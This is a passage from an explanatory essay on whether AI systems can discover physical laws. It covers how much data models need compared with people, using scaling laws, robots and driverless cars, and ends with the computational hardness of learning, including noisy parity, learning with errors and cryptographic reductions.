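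Liu and colleagues therefore used exact coordinates, in a simpler simulation with one planet, a fixed star and a single time step. With exact coordinates, however, small errors grew because the network based each forecast on its previous ones, and the predicted planets eventually fell into the star or flew off to infinity. Adding random errors to the past positions during training largely prevented this, and the network then predicted better than any version with bins.

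The network still used ellipses. The researchers tested for this with linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes could read forces precisely only when the researchers cut the number of past positions available to the network from 100 to two.

| Past positions available | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse | $R^2$ for the force |
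|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The unexplained part of the force thus fell from about 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. However, the version with the long record made better forecasts over long periods, so anyone who chose between the two by those forecasts would have picked the one without the mechanism.

This is good evidence that the 2025 failure came from one training set-up rather than a general limit on transformers, but weaker evidence that a transformer can discover an unknown law. The researchers chose two positions because they already knew that Newtonian motion depends on no more than that. The formula above also shows that a network that accurately predicts the next position from the last two needs only a subtraction to compute the force. And a linear probe shows only that a quantity is present in the network, while the inductive-bias probe tests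 whether the network would use it in a new task. Still, the assumption that only the recent past matters is mild and holds in much of physics.

### Physical laws in generated video

Video generators learn from far more varied material than orbits, but many of them break elementary laws. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Without State*, gave nine of them a picture of a ball on a track and changed only the shape of the track. Conservation of energy requires

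$$v^2=v_0^2+2g(h_0-h),$$

where *v* is the ball's speed at height *h*, and $v_0$ and $h_0$ are its starting speed and height. A ball released from rest can't rise above its starting point, because $v^2$ would be negative. In the generated videos, balls cleared 43 of 49 barriers that were higher than the starting point. When the ball had to bounce off three plates in order, the models with public weights never got the order right, and the closed commercial ones managed it in 12 to 24 per cent of videos. Gravity even depended on the length of the clip. It appeared 5.6 to 7.3 times stronger in a three-second video than in an eight-second one, because the models stretched the action to fill the time.

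Specifying the physics in a prompt doesn't help much either. In one test in *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 metres per second squared, but the resulting motion matched gravity of 11.8, more than the Earth's 9.8.

These generators learned to make all kinds of convincing footage, and precise mechanics is a small part of that. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, tried a narrower kind of training. They fine-tuned six video models on 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling in an earthquake. The training rewarded only matching the video and contained no equation of motion. They then looked for a subtle effect: a pendulum takes slightly longer over a wide swing than over a narrow one. Its period is approximately

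$$T\approx T_0\left(1+\frac{\theta^2}{16}\right),$$

where $T_0$ is the period of a very small swing and $\theta$ is the greatest angle in radians. A 60-degree swing therefore takes about 7 per cent longer than a 10-degree one. The effect accounted for only 0.74 per cent of the movement in the training clips, measured by squared displacement, yet five of the six models reproduced it after seeing two seconds of a swing.

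The best model, Wan, also coped with lamps on longer and shorter rods than any in its training. The rod length implied by its videos was typically within 6.3 per cent of the true one, while the nearest training examples were 14 to 17 per cent away. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with earlier studies, which had found that video models imitate the nearest example when tested outside their training range. Two networks trained from scratch on the same lamp clips made about half of Wan's error on similar cases, but they failed when the lamp started in an unfamiliar position. As with the orbits, the model with the closest fit was not the one that generalised best. Wan's earlier training on ordinary video presumably gave it a better starting point.

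In some failures, the model seems to have the law but fail to apply it. One of the five successful models produced the right swing after two seconds of video of a lamp, but left the lamp hanging motionless in the air when shown only a single picture of it held out at 60 degrees. A picture doesn't show how fast the lamp is moving, and the model apparently could not fill in the speed. Esmati and colleagues found something similar in three other generators. A linear probe of the networks' internal activity could tell possible from impossible videos with up to 81 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing, even though such models generate impossible videos themselves. They caution that this does not prove the networks contain explicit laws. Collisions remain a real weakness. When a version of Wan generated a rocking block hitting the floor, the block lost less than a third of the speed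 it should have lost.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

More footage may not help when two explanations predict the same footage. An experimenter can tell them apart by creating a situation in which their predictions differ. Researchers have tested whether language models can do this in simulated worlds with invented laws. Because the laws are invented, the answer can't have leaked into the training data, which is a risk with models trained on historical text.

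In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an agent places particles in one of 22 worlds, chooses their speeds and charges, and sees how they move. Some worlds contain invisible particles, and in one the force keeps reversing. To pass, the agent must submit a program that accurately predicts new motions and an explanation that meets human-written criteria, as judged by a language model. Claude Opus 4.7 passed on 26.4 per cent of attempts and solved half of the worlds at least once in five tries. GPT-5.5 passed on 21.7 per cent of attempts, up from 0.9 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. Such a large gain between successive models suggests that the low scores do not reflect a fixed limit.

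GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions of the eleven models tested. But after four rounds of experiments, its explanations stopped improving even though its errors kept shrinking. Wiemann and colleagues attribute this to the model settling on a law early and then adjusting the numbers in it. Claude Opus 4.7's explanations kept improving for as long as it could experiment. Both models did better with experiments they chose themselves than with random ones, so part of their success came from choosing informative experiments. They did worst in worlds with something hidden, where the agent first has to suspect that the hidden thing exists.

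In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by telling models only to explore and report what they learned. They put twelve models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes. Fourteen of the rooms had one altered law each. In one of them, a red and a blue ball swapped colours whenever they collided. This could mean that colliding balls exchange colours, or that any collision turns a red ball blue and a blue ball red. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra threw two red balls at each other. They stayed red, which ruled out the second explanation.

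GPT-6 Astra was the only model to identify any altered law with adequate evidence, and it did so in 7 of 42 runs. Almost all its reports were well supported, but most were incomplete. In one, it established that red balls attract each other but not how the attraction depends on distance. It succeeded in 12 of 42 runs when the researchers told it that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue, and in 2 when they stopped it from building its own instruments. With so few runs, either difference could be due to chance, though both are in the expected direction.

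Allowing more actions made no difference. GPT-6 Astra usually stopped after about 40, whether the limit was 100 or 500, and sometimes left its own questions unanswered. An experiment in these rooms takes one line of text and gives an immediate result, so slow equipment or a shortage of data can't explain why it stopped. The agent lacked a sense of what it still had to find out. The researchers supplied some of that with their clue, just as Liu and colleagues supplied the right number of past positions.

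## How much data learning takes

An agent in a simulated room can get a new observation by typing one line. Observations of the real world are usually harder to get, so the number a learner needs matters. Sample complexity is the number of examples that any learner needs to reach a given accuracy on a given kind of problem. Sample efficiency is how few examples a particular learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If people can learn something from a handful of examples, learning it doesn't require millions, and an AI system that needs millions has an inefficient method or a poor prior.

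In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated how much more language AI models learn from than people do. At 2,000 words an hour and 16 waking hours a day, a person encounters about 200 million words by adulthood. AI companies train their leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 50,000 to a million times as much. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives similar figures for early childhood: ten million to a hundred million words for a child, against one to ten trillion for a model.

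Patel thinks the gap persists after this basic training. For each new skill, companies hire hundreds of experts to write worked examples and marking schemes. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt the same task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice.

### What people start with

A common objection is that people have had billions of years of evolution, so a newborn child is nothing like an untrained network. Patel replies that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model takes up terabytes, so evolution can't have stored anything like a trained network in it. The genome is even smaller, about 750 megabytes, since it has three billion base pairs at two bits each. But a short prior can still greatly reduce the data a learner needs. The man with the headaches needed only five days because he knew that exactly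 one food was to blame, which takes one sentence to state. Patel accepts that evolution may have found good settings and goals for learning. His better reply is that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, and evolution can't explain why an already trained model needs the equivalent.

There is good evidence that priors account for some of the gap. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues altered the graphics of a simple platform game. When they disguised the objects so that players could no longer recognise a ladder or a monster, the time people took to finish rose from under two minutes to more than twenty. The change hardly affected a learning program that played a related game, because the program had never relied on prior knowledge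 of objects such as ladders. The experiment doesn't show how much of the players' knowledge was inborn and how much they had learned in childhood.

The same post cites programs that learn quickly without such knowledge. EfficientZero V2 builds its own model of a video game and plans inside it. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games. It did badly where rewards were rare and a player had to explore sensibly, scoring 100 on Private Eye against almost 70,000 for people. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, objected in the comments that a fair comparison with people should count imagined practice as practice. That is reasonable if the aim is to understand brains, but for learning about the physical world, real observations are the scarce resource, since a program can produce imagined ones with more computing.

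A count of words leaves out everything a child sees and touches. Two estimates of how much this adds differ by a factor of thousands. Patel puts all sensory experience up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, still far less than a model gets. The LessWrong post uses measurements of the optic nerve to estimate about $2.4\times10^{15}$ bits of vision by the age of 12, some 15 times the information in a text collection of 40 trillion tokens. The estimates probably differ so much because one moment of vision mostly repeats the last, and nobody knows how much to subtract for that.

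Patel and Byrnes both answer that people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else, although vision supplies nearly all of a sighted person's sensory bits. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) points out that blind children learn language too. So most of those bits can't be necessary for intelligence or language. The other senses may still matter, because a blind child handles objects and takes part in conversations, and a model that only reads does neither.

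### Learning within a prompt

Some critics think Patel measures the wrong kind of learning. One commenter on his essay suggested that models need fewer examples than people to learn a language when the material is in the prompt. The LessWrong post gives more everyday cases. A frontier model can often pick up a new notation from a single example, or use an unfamiliar software library after reading the manual once. On this view, training on trillions of tokens corresponds to a childhood and the prompt to a lesson.

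This fairly answers the remark about the hundred professors, at least for skills that a manual can convey. But fast learning within a prompt seems to depend on the model having seen something similar before. Talkie, the model trained on pre-1931 text, could write only trivial Python programs from the examples it was given. Companies also still pay experts for thousands of worked examples, which they probably wouldn't do if a few in the prompt worked as well. And an ordinary model retains nothing from a prompt once the session ends, so it can't build on earlier lessons for years as a student does.

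### Would a bigger model need less data?

The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, while Patel puts frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is worth about one parameter, people might learn from less data simply because their networks are bigger. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs, make it possible to estimate how much this could help. The best known comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who named their model Chinchilla:

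$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. *E* is the irreducible error, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that $\alpha\approx0.34$ and $\beta\approx0.28$.

Because training computation is proportional to *N* times *D*, a developer with a fixed amount of it can make the model 1 per cent bigger only by using about 1 per cent less data. At the best balance, the benefit of the first change exactly cancels the harm of the second, which requires

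$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The model term is then $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term, and the two add up to $(1+\beta/\alpha)\,B/D^{\beta}$. With unlimited parameters the model term vanishes. A smaller data set $D'$ therefore gives the same loss as before when

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}}=\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{D}{D'}=\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}=\left(1+\frac{0.28}{0.34}\right)^{1/0.28}\approx8.5.$$

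Patel rounds this to 10. Either way, an infinitely large model would still need thousands of times as many words as a person.

The factor by which unlimited parameters would cut the data depends on the exponents and on the starting point. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the formula to the original results and found that the published value of $\beta$ was significantly off. The corrected exponents, about 0.35 and 0.37, give a factor of 7. Patel also assumes that the developer chose the best balance of parameters and data, but frontier developers don't. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Patel's website, reports that they train models on up to 100 times more data per parameter than the formula recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. For a model ten times smaller than the best size for its computing budget and trained on ten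 times as much data, the factor would be about 200.

| Starting point | Data saved by unlimited parameters |
|---|---|
| Best balance, 2022 exponents | 8.5 times |
| Best balance, corrected exponents | 7 times |
| Model ten times too small, with ten times the data, 2022 exponents | about 200 times |

Some of that larger saving comes just from undoing the decision to train a small model. Even so, dividing Patel's gap by 200 leaves a factor of 250 to 5,000, so his conclusion still holds.

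Later work has found a deeper fault in the formula. Its terms for model size and data are separate, so it predicts that extra data help small and large models equally. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that when data are scarce, extra data help large models more. They proposed a formula in which model size and data interact, and its typical error in predicting results at 400 million tokens was a fifth of Chinchilla's. *Skaling* (2026) presents a similar formula that cut the error in predicting bigger models by about two-thirds on one large set of runs. These formulas change the number 8.5 but don't remove the limit. In Xu and colleagues' fitted version, the reducible loss of an infinitely large model is proportional to $D^{-0.125}$, where *D* counts only distinct tokens, so halving that loss takes 256 times as much data.

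Changing the training method also saves data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied how well a model could do with unlimited computing but only 200 million tokens, which is close to the amount of language a person learns from. They discouraged the model from memorising, trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. By their estimate, this reached the same loss as the usual approach with 5.17 times less data. In the Slowrun contest, which allows 100 million tokens and unlimited computing, the starting recipe described in *q0* (2026) already matches a reference model trained on a billion tokens.

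Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that with 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe produces worse models once training exceeds about $10^{19}$ operations. When they adjusted the settings to the model's size and averaged several models, the loss was still falling at ten times that much computing. But these models are all small, and their skills are far from human. The largest model that Xu and colleagues trained on 100 million tokens with their best method answered 55 per cent of yes-or-no reading questions correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

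Loss may also be the wrong measure. The reader who raised the point about learning a language noted that people would do much worse than models at guessing the next token, so comparing the two by loss is unfair. Another reader suggested that a small further drop in loss might suddenly make a model learn new tasks faster. The formulas predict only loss, so they can't rule this out, but they give no reason to expect it either.

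### How children learn words

Early childhood allows a more even comparison, because researchers can train a model on about as many words as a child hears. In August 2026 Frank, in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed checklists on which parents had marked the words their children said. The data covered 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow with age *t* as

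$$\frac{p}{1-p}\propto t^{\kappa}.$$

If each hour of speech taught a child as much as the one before, $\kappa$ would be 1. Frank's estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. If a typical child has a 10 per cent chance of saying a particular word at 18 months, the chance at 24 months would be 13 per cent with $\kappa=1$, but 70 per cent with $\kappa=10.6$. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo.

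Frank then trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Their $\kappa$ was about 1, whether he followed one model through its training or trained a separate model on each of several data sets of increasing size.

One possible explanation is that children learn how to learn, using the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. Another is that their brains mature, which depends little on the data. Parents also reported what children said, not what they understood, so better control of the tongue would look like faster learning. Frank's results can't separate these causes. If learning to learn is the main one, AI developers may be able to copy it, and larger models' ability to learn within a prompt may be an early form of it. Frank notes that models usually gain this ability only after training on far more data than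 a child receives.

Grammar shows a similar pattern. English speakers turn "the man who did read the book will leave" into a question by moving "will" to the front, not "did". Children learn this by about five, although they rarely hear sentences that demonstrate it. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues tested models on four such phenomena. The models did better than chance after 10 million words, so a learner doesn't need inborn grammar to get started, but they then improved more slowly than children as the input grew. The team also built in three kinds of bias that might help, which improved the models' grammar in general but not consistently on the four phenomena.

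Feng and colleagues trained small models on transcripts of home recordings from 20 families, about 2.8 million tokens in all. The GPT-2 version chose the grammatical sentence about 67 per cent of the time, but on questions about everyday physical and social situations it scored 50 per cent, the same as guessing. That score is unsurprising with so little text. A transcript also leaves out most of what a child learns from, such as the table in view when someone says "put it there".

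### Robots

Patel points out that a person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, so the arms themselves are already good enough for a lot of useful work. Companies have recorded millions of hours of demonstrations, but robots trained on them still can't do complex, open-ended jobs. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia nevertheless believe that training on large amounts of data will make humanoid robots capable of surgery or factory work within a few years.

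The best-known argument for a longer wait is Ken Goldberg's *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, cites an estimate that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need different data, which pairs video with motor commands. The largest such collection he knew of held about one year's worth, which many teams had jointly gathered in under a year. At that rate, it would take about 100,000 years to collect as much data for robots.

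As a forecast this is far too pessimistic, because the rate of data collection isn't fixed. A million hours is 114 years, so if Patel's "millions" is right, the total had already reached a few centuries by mid-2026. A million working robots could record 100,000 years of data in about five weeks. A robot may also not need as much data as a chatbot. But nobody will put a million robots to work before they are useful. Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs and using conventional engineering to fill the gaps in what the robots have learned. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort parcels.

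Simulation can speed up data collection by running thousands of virtual robots at once. Goldberg says it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. It is much less reliable for handling objects, where the result depends on friction, slight bending and the exact points of contact. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Internet video is another large source of data, with about 35,000 years of it on YouTube, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from a flat picture.

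To measure directly how much adding data helps, *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) trained versions of one robot system on increasing amounts of data and tested them on tasks outside their training.

| Hours of training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% |

The curve shows no sign of flattening, although the researchers did not hold the amount of computation constant, so more data may not account for all of the improvement. Progress is still slow. Between 5,000 and 30,000 hours, the failure rate fell from 72.7 to 55.9 per cent. If each further sixfold increase in data cut failures by the same proportion, a success rate of 90 per cent would take almost 4 billion hours, or more than 400,000 years. Four data points are too few for so long an extrapolation, and the curve was steepest between the last two, but the calculation shows why roboticists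 want better methods as well as more data.

In the same experiment, the largest model flipped objects in 20 per cent of attempts on a second type of robot, with only 1.2 hours of flipping data from that machine. Versions with less data overall did worse on such rare skills, so experience with other tasks and machines seems to help. Narrow tasks can need very little data. In *UMR* (2026), robots learned individual tasks from three to ten minutes of human demonstration each, and with more data their success on two long tasks rose from 82 to 96 per cent.

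Precision is expensive, however. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) reports that for three tasks, including putting a peg in a hole, the number of demonstrations *n* needed for a given success rate followed

$$\log n=a+\frac{b}{P-c},$$

where *P* is the permitted error, *c* is a limit that depends on the system, and *a* and *b* are constants. As the permitted error approaches the limit, the data needed grow explosively. If the second term multiplies the data by ten at some distance from the limit, it multiplies them by a hundred at half that distance and by ten thousand at a quarter. Near *c*, a better camera or gripper would probably help more than any realistic number of demonstrations.

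### Driverless cars

A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel says that even counting the teenager's 16 years of general experience, Waymo and Tesla needed at least a thousand times as much data. The mileages in the LessWrong post support this for Tesla but less clearly for Waymo. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's roughly 200 million driverless miles would take about 70 times as many hours as a 16-year-old has been awake, and the 10 billion miles that Tesla's customers have driven under supervision would take about 3,600 times as many. Counting the billions of simulated miles Waymo has also trained on would raise its figure. But Waymo's cars covered most of their driverless miles after they could already drive well, so that total doesn't measure how many miles they needed to learn.

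Waymo's record shows that inefficient learning can still produce a good driver. The company's own analysis, reported by Fortune in November 2026, found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. The cars still have trouble with rare situations. That month California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get round the police cars holding back traffic. Most human drivers would have understood the scene without practice.

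The LessWrong post attributes much of the cars' need for data to their small computers. Tesla's current hardware can hold about 32 billion parameters, several thousand times fewer than the brain has synapses, and scaling laws imply that a small model needs more data. The post's author gives a 60 per cent chance that a vastly larger version of EfficientZero, with about two years of varied driving experience, could drive as well as a person. Byrnes doubts that size is the obstacle. He argues that no known algorithm could learn to drive a real car in 30 hours, even after the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, books and videos. He thinks somebody would have used such an algorithm if it existed, because that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The post's author replied that it might not have been easier, since such a model would be too big for a car. Nobody has run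 the experiment, so the dispute is unresolved.

### Could AI find a better way to learn?

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argued in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) that the amount of data today's AI systems need is a poor guide to what later systems will need. He grants that trained networks transfer badly to new tasks, but argues that learning algorithms can transfer well. A network that has mastered chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, the algorithm that mastered chess, also mastered Go when trained on it. The transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. The human brain evolved among hunters on the savannah, yet it can learn string theory. The brain also shows that much more efficient learning is possible, and if AI researchers inside a data centre found an algorithm as efficient, Davidson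 expects that it would work on real jobs too. A thousand people in each occupation could then record their work for four months, which would give the AI about 300 years of experience in each to learn from. Jobs without such records would be harder.

Davidson's examples show that an algorithm developed in one domain can work in another, but not that it will learn as efficiently there. By Byrnes's figure, AlphaZero played 40 million practice games to master one game, which was feasible because a computer can play a game of Go against itself in moments. The transformer works on robots, but the robots still need tens of thousands of hours of data. An algorithm developed on programming problems might be efficient because its priors suit code, and be no better than current algorithms at learning to handle wet laundry. The brain is Davidson's strongest example, since it learns both digital and physical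 tasks from little data. It shows that a broadly efficient learner can exist, but not how hard one would be to find. Davidson proposes testing each candidate algorithm on very different digital tasks and a few physical ones, which should at least expose those that are efficient only on a narrow range of tasks.

Davidson himself also says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved so far. Many forecasts of rapid AI progress rely on past gains in "algorithmic" efficiency. One estimate of these gains, cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), is that models became 22,000 times more efficient in about ten years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that most of the measured progress may come from better data. Beren Millidge argued the same in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), based on his experience in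 the field. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the gain at about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay the same, which would be only about 110 times in a decade.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a direct test. The experimenters paired training recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025 and measured how much computation each pair needed to reach a given score. Better data cut the computation by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The test probably understates what the recipes contributed, because it used small models and fairly easy questions, and some design improvements help only in large models. Most of the text collections were selected from the same stock of web pages, which better filtering can't enlarge.

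However, these studies measure savings in computation, and an algorithm can use less computation without needing fewer examples. They also cover a period when text was plentiful and developers had little reason to use less of it. When researchers did try, in the fixed-data experiments described above, fairly simple changes reduced the data needed by a factor of five to ten. Such experiments can reuse the same text, so AI researchers could run thousands of them without collecting new data from the world.

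## When learning takes too much computation

A learner that needs few examples may still need an impractical amount of computation to find the rule behind them. Cryptography depends on this, because someone who intercepts enough encrypted traffic usually has enough information to determine the key but no practical way to compute it. Some encryption schemes are based directly on a learning problem, such as "learning with rounding", which requires recovering hidden numbers from rounded sums. Some people infer from this that learning is hard in general, and that learning about the physical or social world may be hard too, though the second claim needs much more support than the first.

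### Enough data and enough computation

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of learning, known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, that treats data and computation separately. The learner sees random examples, each with a correct label. A bank might see borrowers' credit histories, labelled by whether they repaid. The learner also knows a class *H* of possible rules, one of which produced the labels. It must find, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a rule that correctly labels at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of new examples from the same source. It learns efficiently if the number of examples and the number of computing steps both grow no faster than a fixed power of $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the size of the input.

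The amount of data is rarely the obstacle, as Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, shows with a short proof. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time fits *m* random examples with probability below $(1-\epsilon)^m$. There are at most $|H|$ such rules, so the chance that any of them fits is below $|H|(1-\epsilon)^m$. This is less than $\delta$ when

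$$m=\frac1\epsilon\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}.$$

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible rules. Suppose the man with the headaches wants to be 90 per cent sure of finding a rule that is right for 90 per cent of menus. If one of thirty foods is to blame, 57 random menus are enough. If any combination of foods might matter, there are $2^{2^{30}}$ possible rules, and the formula gives more than seven billion menus.

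The theorem guarantees that a rule that fits the examples is probably a good one. It provides no method for finding such a rule.

### A hidden parity rule

Suppose each input is a row of 256 random bits, and someone has secretly chosen some of the positions. The label is 1 if the chosen positions contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. There are $2^{256}$ such parity rules, or about $10^{77}$. Any two of them disagree on half of all inputs, so each example eliminates about half of the wrong rules, and about 260 examples are usually enough to identify the right one. A computer can also find it quickly, because each example gives an equation in 256 unknowns, and elimination, as in school algebra, solves the equations in about 17 million steps.

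Now suppose that a random 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. Each label then carries

$$1+0.1\log_2 0.1+0.9\log_2 0.9\approx0.53$$

bits of information, so about 256/0.53 ≈ 480 examples determine the rule in principle. But elimination no longer works, because it adds equations together and their errors accumulate. The sum of two examples has the wrong label 18 per cent of the time, and the sum of a hundred is practically a coin toss. Trying every rule would take $2^{256}$ steps. At a billion billion rules a second, that is more than $10^{51}$ years.

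There are much better methods. If examples are plentiful, the learner can pick 256 of them, solve the equations as if every label were correct, and test the answer on other examples. If the answer fails, it starts again with another 256. All the labels are correct about once in 500 billion attempts, so the whole search takes roughly $10^{19}$ steps. Training a very small language model takes about as many, so this particular rule can be learned in practice. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2003) describes a method whose running time grows slightly more slowly, roughly as $2^{cn/\log n}$ for *n* bits and some constant *c*. Both methods still take too much computation when the rule is long enough.

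| Method | Size of the search for 256 bits | Size of the search for 2,560 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Try every rule | $2^{256}$ | $2^{2560}$ |
| Guess a set of correct examples | $2^{39}$ | $2^{389}$ |
| Blum and colleagues, taking *c* as 1 | $2^{32}$ | $2^{226}$ |

No known algorithm has a better growth rate than this last one, and finding one would be a breakthrough, according to *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2024).

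Learning with errors is a similar problem that uses larger numbers and clock arithmetic. Suppose the hidden numbers are 3 and 41, and an example has the coefficients 20 and 7. The sum is 20 × 3 + 7 × 41 = 347, which leaves 47 on a clock with 100 hours. The learner sees this answer with a small random error, perhaps as 48. Learning with rounding has no random error, but the learner sees the answer only to the nearest ten, which here is 50. The difficulty therefore doesn't depend on randomness, but it does depend on the clock, because without it the learner could find the hidden numbers by ordinary linear regression.

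The fastest known algorithms for learning with errors take exponential time. A much faster one would also let quantum computers quickly solve several problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe those problems are hard even for quantum computers, so they use learning with errors in ciphers.

### How a learner could break a cipher

In 1989 Michael Kearns and Valiant proved that some learning problems are at least as hard as breaking well-known ciphers. They used a reduction, a way of turning a solution to one problem into a solution to another.

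One of the ciphers was RSA, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it requires the private key. An attacker can therefore make examples by choosing a million messages and encrypting them. Each encrypted message is an input, and one bit of the original is its label. The rule that connects input to label is decryption with the private key, which a fairly small circuit can carry out. If an algorithm could efficiently learn every rule that a small circuit can carry out, the attacker could use it to learn this one, and then read other people's messages without finding the private key.

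So if RSA is secure, no such algorithm exists. Aaronson notes that the same is true of learning even simple grammars from random examples of correct and incorrect sentences. A different kind of neural network would not help, because the proof applies even if the learner can express its rule in any form a computer can run efficiently.

However, RSA is assumed, not proven, to be secure, and a large quantum computer could break it with an algorithm that Peter Shor found in 1994. More recent hardness results mostly rely on lattice problems or learning with errors instead. The proof also concerns learning *every* rule in a class, so an algorithm could fail on ciphers and still learn all the rules that anyone cares about.

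### Hardness under more natural conditions

Cryptographers design ciphers to be unlearnable, so researchers have looked for similar difficulties in less contrived settings. In *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) studied very simple neural networks, which have a single layer of units between input and output. The inputs are independent random numbers from a bell curve, and the labels are the network's outputs with small bell-curve errors added. They proved that no efficient algorithm can learn all such networks, or even do slightly better than always guessing the average label. The proof assumes that quantum computers cannot efficiently estimate the shortest distance between points in a lattice. The best known efficient method for estimating this distance dates from 1982, and its answer can be wrong by an exponentially large factor.

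The difficult networks work like the clock in learning with errors. Their output rises and falls in a sawtooth pattern as the input moves in one hidden direction. With 10,000 inputs, the output goes through about 200 cycles for a typical change in that direction, so a guess at the direction that is off by one degree predicts nothing. Shamir (2016) had found in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* that for such rules the gradient, the slope that a network follows downhill during training, carries almost no information about the right direction. Other researchers had found efficient algorithms for one-layer networks whose weights meet certain conditions, so the difficulty comes from unusual weights.

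Real data also differ from random numbers. A photograph has millions of pixels, but pictures of a face vary in far fewer ways, such as its angle, expression and lighting. Many researchers therefore think that real data lie near a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible inputs. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) proved that this isn't enough to make learning easy, even if the surface has no sharp bends. They constructed smooth curves that pass through exponentially many corners of a high-dimensional cube, much as a long enough thread can wind through every part of a room. A rule defined on those corners can be as hard to learn as a cipher is to break.

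Learning becomes easy if the surface is also small enough for the examples to cover it, because the learner can then copy the label of the nearest example. If neighbouring examples must be within a distance *r*, the number needed to cover a surface with *d* dimensions is proportional to its volume divided by $r^d$. For *r* = 0.1, dividing by $r^d$ multiplies the volume by a thousand in three dimensions and by $10^{20}$ in twenty. Kiani and colleagues think real data probably lie between the easy and hard cases, because the data's dimension varies from place to place.

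The result closest to physics concerns phases of matter, such as the magnetic and non-magnetic states of a material. In *Hardness of recognizing phases of matter*, Schuster, Kufel and colleagues (2026) proved that for some quantum states, the computation needed to recognise the phase grows exponentially with the correlation range, the greatest distance over which parts of the system are noticeably correlated. If the computation doubled with each unit of distance, increasing the range from 30 to 60 units would multiply it by about a billion. The proof assumes that quantum computers need exponential time to solve the learning with errors problem.

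A version without quantum mechanics is easier to picture. Take a row of bits that are either all 0 or all 1, like the aligned atoms in a magnet. Put a random bit beside each one, divide the row into blocks, and scramble each block with a secret procedure that treats 0 and 1 symmetrically. Distant blocks still encode the same original bit, and anyone who knows the procedure can check this immediately, but the row looks random to everyone else.

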